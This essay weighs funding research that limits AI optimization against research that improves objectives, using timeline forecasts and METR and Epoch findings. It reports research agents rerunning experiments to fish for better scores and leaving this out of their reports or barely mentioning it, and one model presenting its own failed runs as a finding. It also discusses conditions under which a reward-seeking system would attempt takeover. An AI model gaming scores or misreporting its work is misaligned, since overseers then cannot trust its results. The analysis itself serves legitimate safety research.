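If several funders are looking for neglected ideas and work on limiting optimization still gets little money, that is some evidence that they haven't simply overlooked it. But funders can support only the proposals they receive, and a field of 10 to 50 people may not send many. A call for proposals on limiting optimization, with money for engineers and a requirement to report how much the limits reduce performance, would help show whether the field lacks money or good projects.

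## How timelines change the answer

A new grant may take two or three years to produce a method that developers can use, so its value depends on how soon AI systems become powerful enough for a failed proxy to do lasting damage. Estimates of that date are called timelines. If the date is near, a good objective may not be finished in time. That is a reason to shift research toward limits, but only toward those that can be ready sooner, since a limit that needs another five years of theory would also be late.

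If little time is left, the useful methods are those developers can already apply. Several limits on optimization qualify, including early stopping, pessimistic selection among finished responses, and MONA, which has worked on a language model in small experiments. A developer could use them as a safety margin around a reward it does not fully trust. Short timelines are a poor reason to work on limits that still depend on unsolved theory, such as quantilizing every step of a long task or staying close to Cohen's pessimistic imitator. Someone who thinks only those limits would be strong enough should favour improving the objective when time is short, since developers already know how to close loopholes in tests and train better judges.

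Long timelines favour slow foundational work, and both families have plenty of it to do. One open problem is when limits on single steps add up to a safe limit on a whole task. Another is how to run a debate so that a dishonest debater cannot hide one false claim among many true ones. Both seem likely to take more than two years, and a solution to either could still be useful after today's training methods are replaced.

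### How uncertain the date is

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for powerful AI, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. The two forecasts use different thresholds, so they are only roughly comparable. A three-year project has about a 10% chance of finishing too late by Ord's estimate, and between 27% and 50% by Kokotajlo's.

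The most detailed evidence on the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the researchers. They attribute most of the speed-up to AI, which mainly assists staff and does little research alone. They saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but were not confident about this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

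thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a simple extrapolation that AI may be less than a year from fully taking over the improvement of AI. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026, before METR published, that such self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. METR's finding makes early dates more likely, but it concerns tasks with clear goals, and progress on those may say little about progress on work that nobody can score. It also affects planning whatever the date turns out to be. At twice the earlier pace, a three-year project has to stay relevant through what used to be six years of progress.

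### An example with invented payoffs

Imagine that a funder can pay for one team, and that time will turn out to be either short or long. A team working on limits would do 4 units of good if time is short, because developers could apply its results at once. If time is long it would do only 1, because better objectives would eventually do most of the same job. A team working on objectives would do 2 units if time is short and 5 if it is long. With p as the chance that time is short, the expected values are:

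limits:  4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

objectives:  2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p

Research on limiting optimization and research on improving the objective are worth the same on average when the probability of short timelines is two thirds. A funder who thinks short timelines are 50% likely should choose improving the objective, which is then worth 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for limiting optimization. At 80%, the funder should choose limiting optimization, which is then worth 3.4, compared with 2.6 for improving the objective.

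Changing a single payoff can move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Chance of short timelines above which limits are better |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Limits are worth 3 instead of 4 if time is short | 80% |
| Limits are worth 2 instead of 4 if time is short | Never better |
| Objectives are worth 3 instead of 5 if time is long | 50% |
| Limits are worth 4 instead of 1 if time is long | 33% |

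The third row could describe a limit that still needs theory, and the last row could describe a theoretical result that keeps its value for decades. The last change reverses the advice for the funder at 50%. Two funders who agree about the date can still disagree about the grant, so they might learn more by comparing how ready each method is.

A funder with enough money for two teams could pay for one of each. In the original example, that yields an average of 3 units per team whether time is short or long. If short and long timelines are equally likely, the expected yield is half a unit per team lower than with two objective teams, but there is no risk of getting only 2. Splitting looks even better if a second team on the same topic would add less than the first. Ord recommends hedging toward early arrival, since the world will be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already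 work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging.

### Using a limited system as a bridge

Gillen hopes to use a limited system to speed up the slower work. The plan has four stages:

1. Developers build a capable system and cap its optimization according to how reliable its proxy is.
2. They give it one bounded task at a time, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem. It learns each task from good and bad examples with human ratings of the results, so nobody has to write down human values in full.
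3. Researchers check its results and use them to find a more permanent solution to alignment.
4. They build a more powerful system with that solution and relax the limit.

Gillen does not expect the first system to stay safe forever, because even an agent that optimizes softly might gradually drift from what people want. The limit only has to last until stage 4. The plan therefore puts the two kinds of work in sequence, with limits protecting the research that produces a better objective.

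A limited system first has to be capable enough to do useful research. Gillen makes a rough comparison, which he warns against trusting too far. If the trusted distribution is human behaviour, he suggests, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is about as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, which would make it a good research assistant. But if progress depends on an idea that only one human attempt in a million would produce, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 1,000 attempts.

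Developers could run it 1,000 times and keep the best result. Picking the best of 1,000 can make any given result up to 1,000 times more likely, on top of the factor of 1,000 that the limit already allows, for a combined factor of up to a million. The limit then gives little protection, and safety depends on whether whoever picks the result can tell good research from research that only looks good.

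The plan also works only if developers wait. If a limited system takes a year to do the necessary research and a rival removes its own limits in the meantime, the rival gains what used to be two years of progress, at the pace METR estimates. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR was still studying the speed-up at Anthropic when Amodei made the call.

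Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that companies would wait, especially since competition tends to erode limits. Stronger evidence would be a company keeping a costly limit on its best system for several months while a rival went ahead without one. Companies also have to recognize when to wait. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

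### Satisfying cheap preferences as a stopgap

A 2026 proposal offers another way to get safe work out of an imperfect system. Training may leave a system with motives its developers never intended, such as a drive to get high scores from whatever grades its work. Under the proposal, developers would satisfy such motives when doing so takes few resources, for as long as they do not catch the system behaving dangerously. The proposal compares these motives to hunger, which can lead a decent person to steal but causes no trouble once the person has eaten. A system that is sure of a high score has little to gain by cheating for one. In that respect, the proposal resembles the reshaped rewards that level off at high values.

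Developers would first offer the system choices between a guaranteed benefit and a gamble on a better one, to find out how much is enough. They would then provide that benefit after every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. For a system that seeks reward, the benefit could be a training update that is computed with the maximum reward but never applied to the deployed model. Computing an update for every output would raise running costs by about 70%.

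The proposal requires that the system have few ambitious motives besides its drive for reward. If 90% of its drive is for reward and 10% is for long-term power, satisfying the drive for reward may leave a system that acts almost entirely to gain power. Satisfying that drive also should not make the system much less useful, although the system will probably try less hard, and further training might fix this.

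The system must also trust the developers and be unsure that it could seize control. In the proposal's example, a system will not give up a guaranteed payment for a gamble that has more than a 1% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it is certain that the developers will pay, it would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 99%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will pay, a takeover with about a 50% chance of success is enough.

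In the proposal, satiation is a second line of defence. The first is to prevent unintended motives, slowing development if necessary. Payments are not expected to restrain systems far more powerful than people. Satiation best suits the kind of system the bridge plan might have to use, one that mostly wants to help, cannot yet take over, and does sloppy safety research because it is trying to get a good grade.

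Finding out what a system would accept may be the hardest part. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and refused both options in the other.

### Which research AI systems can take over

Some evidence already suggests that the bridge plan can meet its second requirement, research that people can check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes research agents built with Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to repair one known failure in a model by training the model further. The failures included deception, flattery and compliance with prompts designed to defeat a model's safety rules. Benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether a repair worked, so nobody had to judge the agents' reasoning. The agents mitigated such failures, and starting them on ideas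 written by people did not improve their results.

That is objective-improving work, but experiments on limits can use automatic grading too:

| Research | What a program can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a known bias from a reward model | The bias and the quality of answers after training | Whether a bias that nobody measured grew |
| Debates on questions with known answers | How often the judge is right | Whether judges do as well when nobody knows the answer |
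| Limits on training, tested with planted exploits | How often the system cheats and how much performance it loses | Whether real exploits resemble the planted ones |
| Theorems about quantilizers | Whether the proof is valid | Whether its assumptions hold for a real agent |

Limits on optimization may have a small advantage because researchers can invent a true objective and measure how a limit performs against it, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. Amplified oversight is meant for tasks that nobody can judge, so tests with known answers leave out the cases that matter most.

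An automatic score is itself a proxy, and research agents exploit it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new training technique, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. It compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

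When the agents failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

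Checking takes judgment, and the models are weaker at that. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch's own work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

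Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results are compatible with METR's because Epoch asked released models to work alone, while METR studied people who use AI, including unreleased models, in their research. AI helps a great deal when a task has a clear score. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people a randomly assigned AI model and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot covers a single task, scored by running time, which is about as reliable as a measure can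 be.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects to handing alignment research to AI agents, even if they don't deliberately sabotage it. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is aligned, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much the results prove. Flaws in that judgment may go unnoticed. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce so many studies that people miss how the studies are connected.

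If five independent studies each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of each study's risk comes from a blind spot they all share, all five will miss the flaw at least one time in ten. A hundred more studies by the same model would not lower that minimum. Checks by people or by quite different models could, if they do not share the blind spot.

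### What automation leaves for people

Whether automation makes the remaining human work more valuable depends on how well AI can substitute for it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined this for coding in July 2026. If coding and other work each take half of a researcher's time, and neither can replace the other, even instant coding can at most double output. This may help explain why, in METR's assessment, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Self-reports are unreliable, though, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

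If an alignment project needs 50 days of experiments that a program can grade and 50 days of human judgment, and AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. Saving ten days of judgment would have shortened the original project by 10%, but it shortens the faster one by about 18%. People who can judge whether a planted exploit is realistic, or whether a benchmark measures honesty, therefore become more valuable both for limiting optimization and for improving the objective.

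The advantage lasts only while AI is worse than people at the judgment. It also disappears if developers skip the judgment and act on the automatic scores, which would remove a bottleneck but introduce hidden errors. While the advantage lasts, a newcomer has less reason to spend years on routine corrections to reward models or on testing KL penalties one setting at a time, because AI agents may soon do both cheaply.

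### When to do each kind of work

Ord made a related argument in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to work on existential risks. One reason to wait is that people foresee distant problems poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk or do work that later researchers could do more easily with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done far in advance was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

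Other considerations favour starting early. Work that changes a field's direction, builds lasting skills or brings in more people does more good the sooner it happens. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin.

When Ord wrote this, surveys of experts put the main danger 25 to 35 years away. His current median is about 12 years, and many estimates are shorter, so nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to postpone direct research. It still counts against work that depends on the details of today's systems. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, and nine more years could change the core technology just as much. Taylor's 2015 bound on quantilizers still holds after such changes because it does not depend on how an agent works inside, but a penalty tuned for one generation of reward models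 may not work for the next.

Comparing limits that reduce performance by the same amount would help set the field's direction, so it makes sense to do this early, whatever the timeline. If limits turned out to remove most of the value on hard tasks, funders could move people elsewhere before those people had spent years on the theory. Growing the small field that works on limits would take longer. Ord recalls that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, and that it now has hundreds of practitioners. A similar effort that began today would mature too late to help on Kokotajlo's median timeline, but with a couple of years to spare on Ord's.

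Serial depth matters most for limits on optimization that still need theory. Researchers first have to find the condition under which limiting single steps is safe, then turn it into an algorithm, test that on a modern model, and fit it into a company's training process. If each stage took a year, hiring ten times as many people at the end would not shorten four years to a few months. AI may speed up the proofs and tests, but people would still have to decide whether the assumptions fit a real agent. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

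Ord also allows for some early direct research when it shows which problems deserve more attention. A small trial of a quantilizer on a current language model would qualify. Even a disappointing result would help a funder decide whether the four-year sequence is worth starting.
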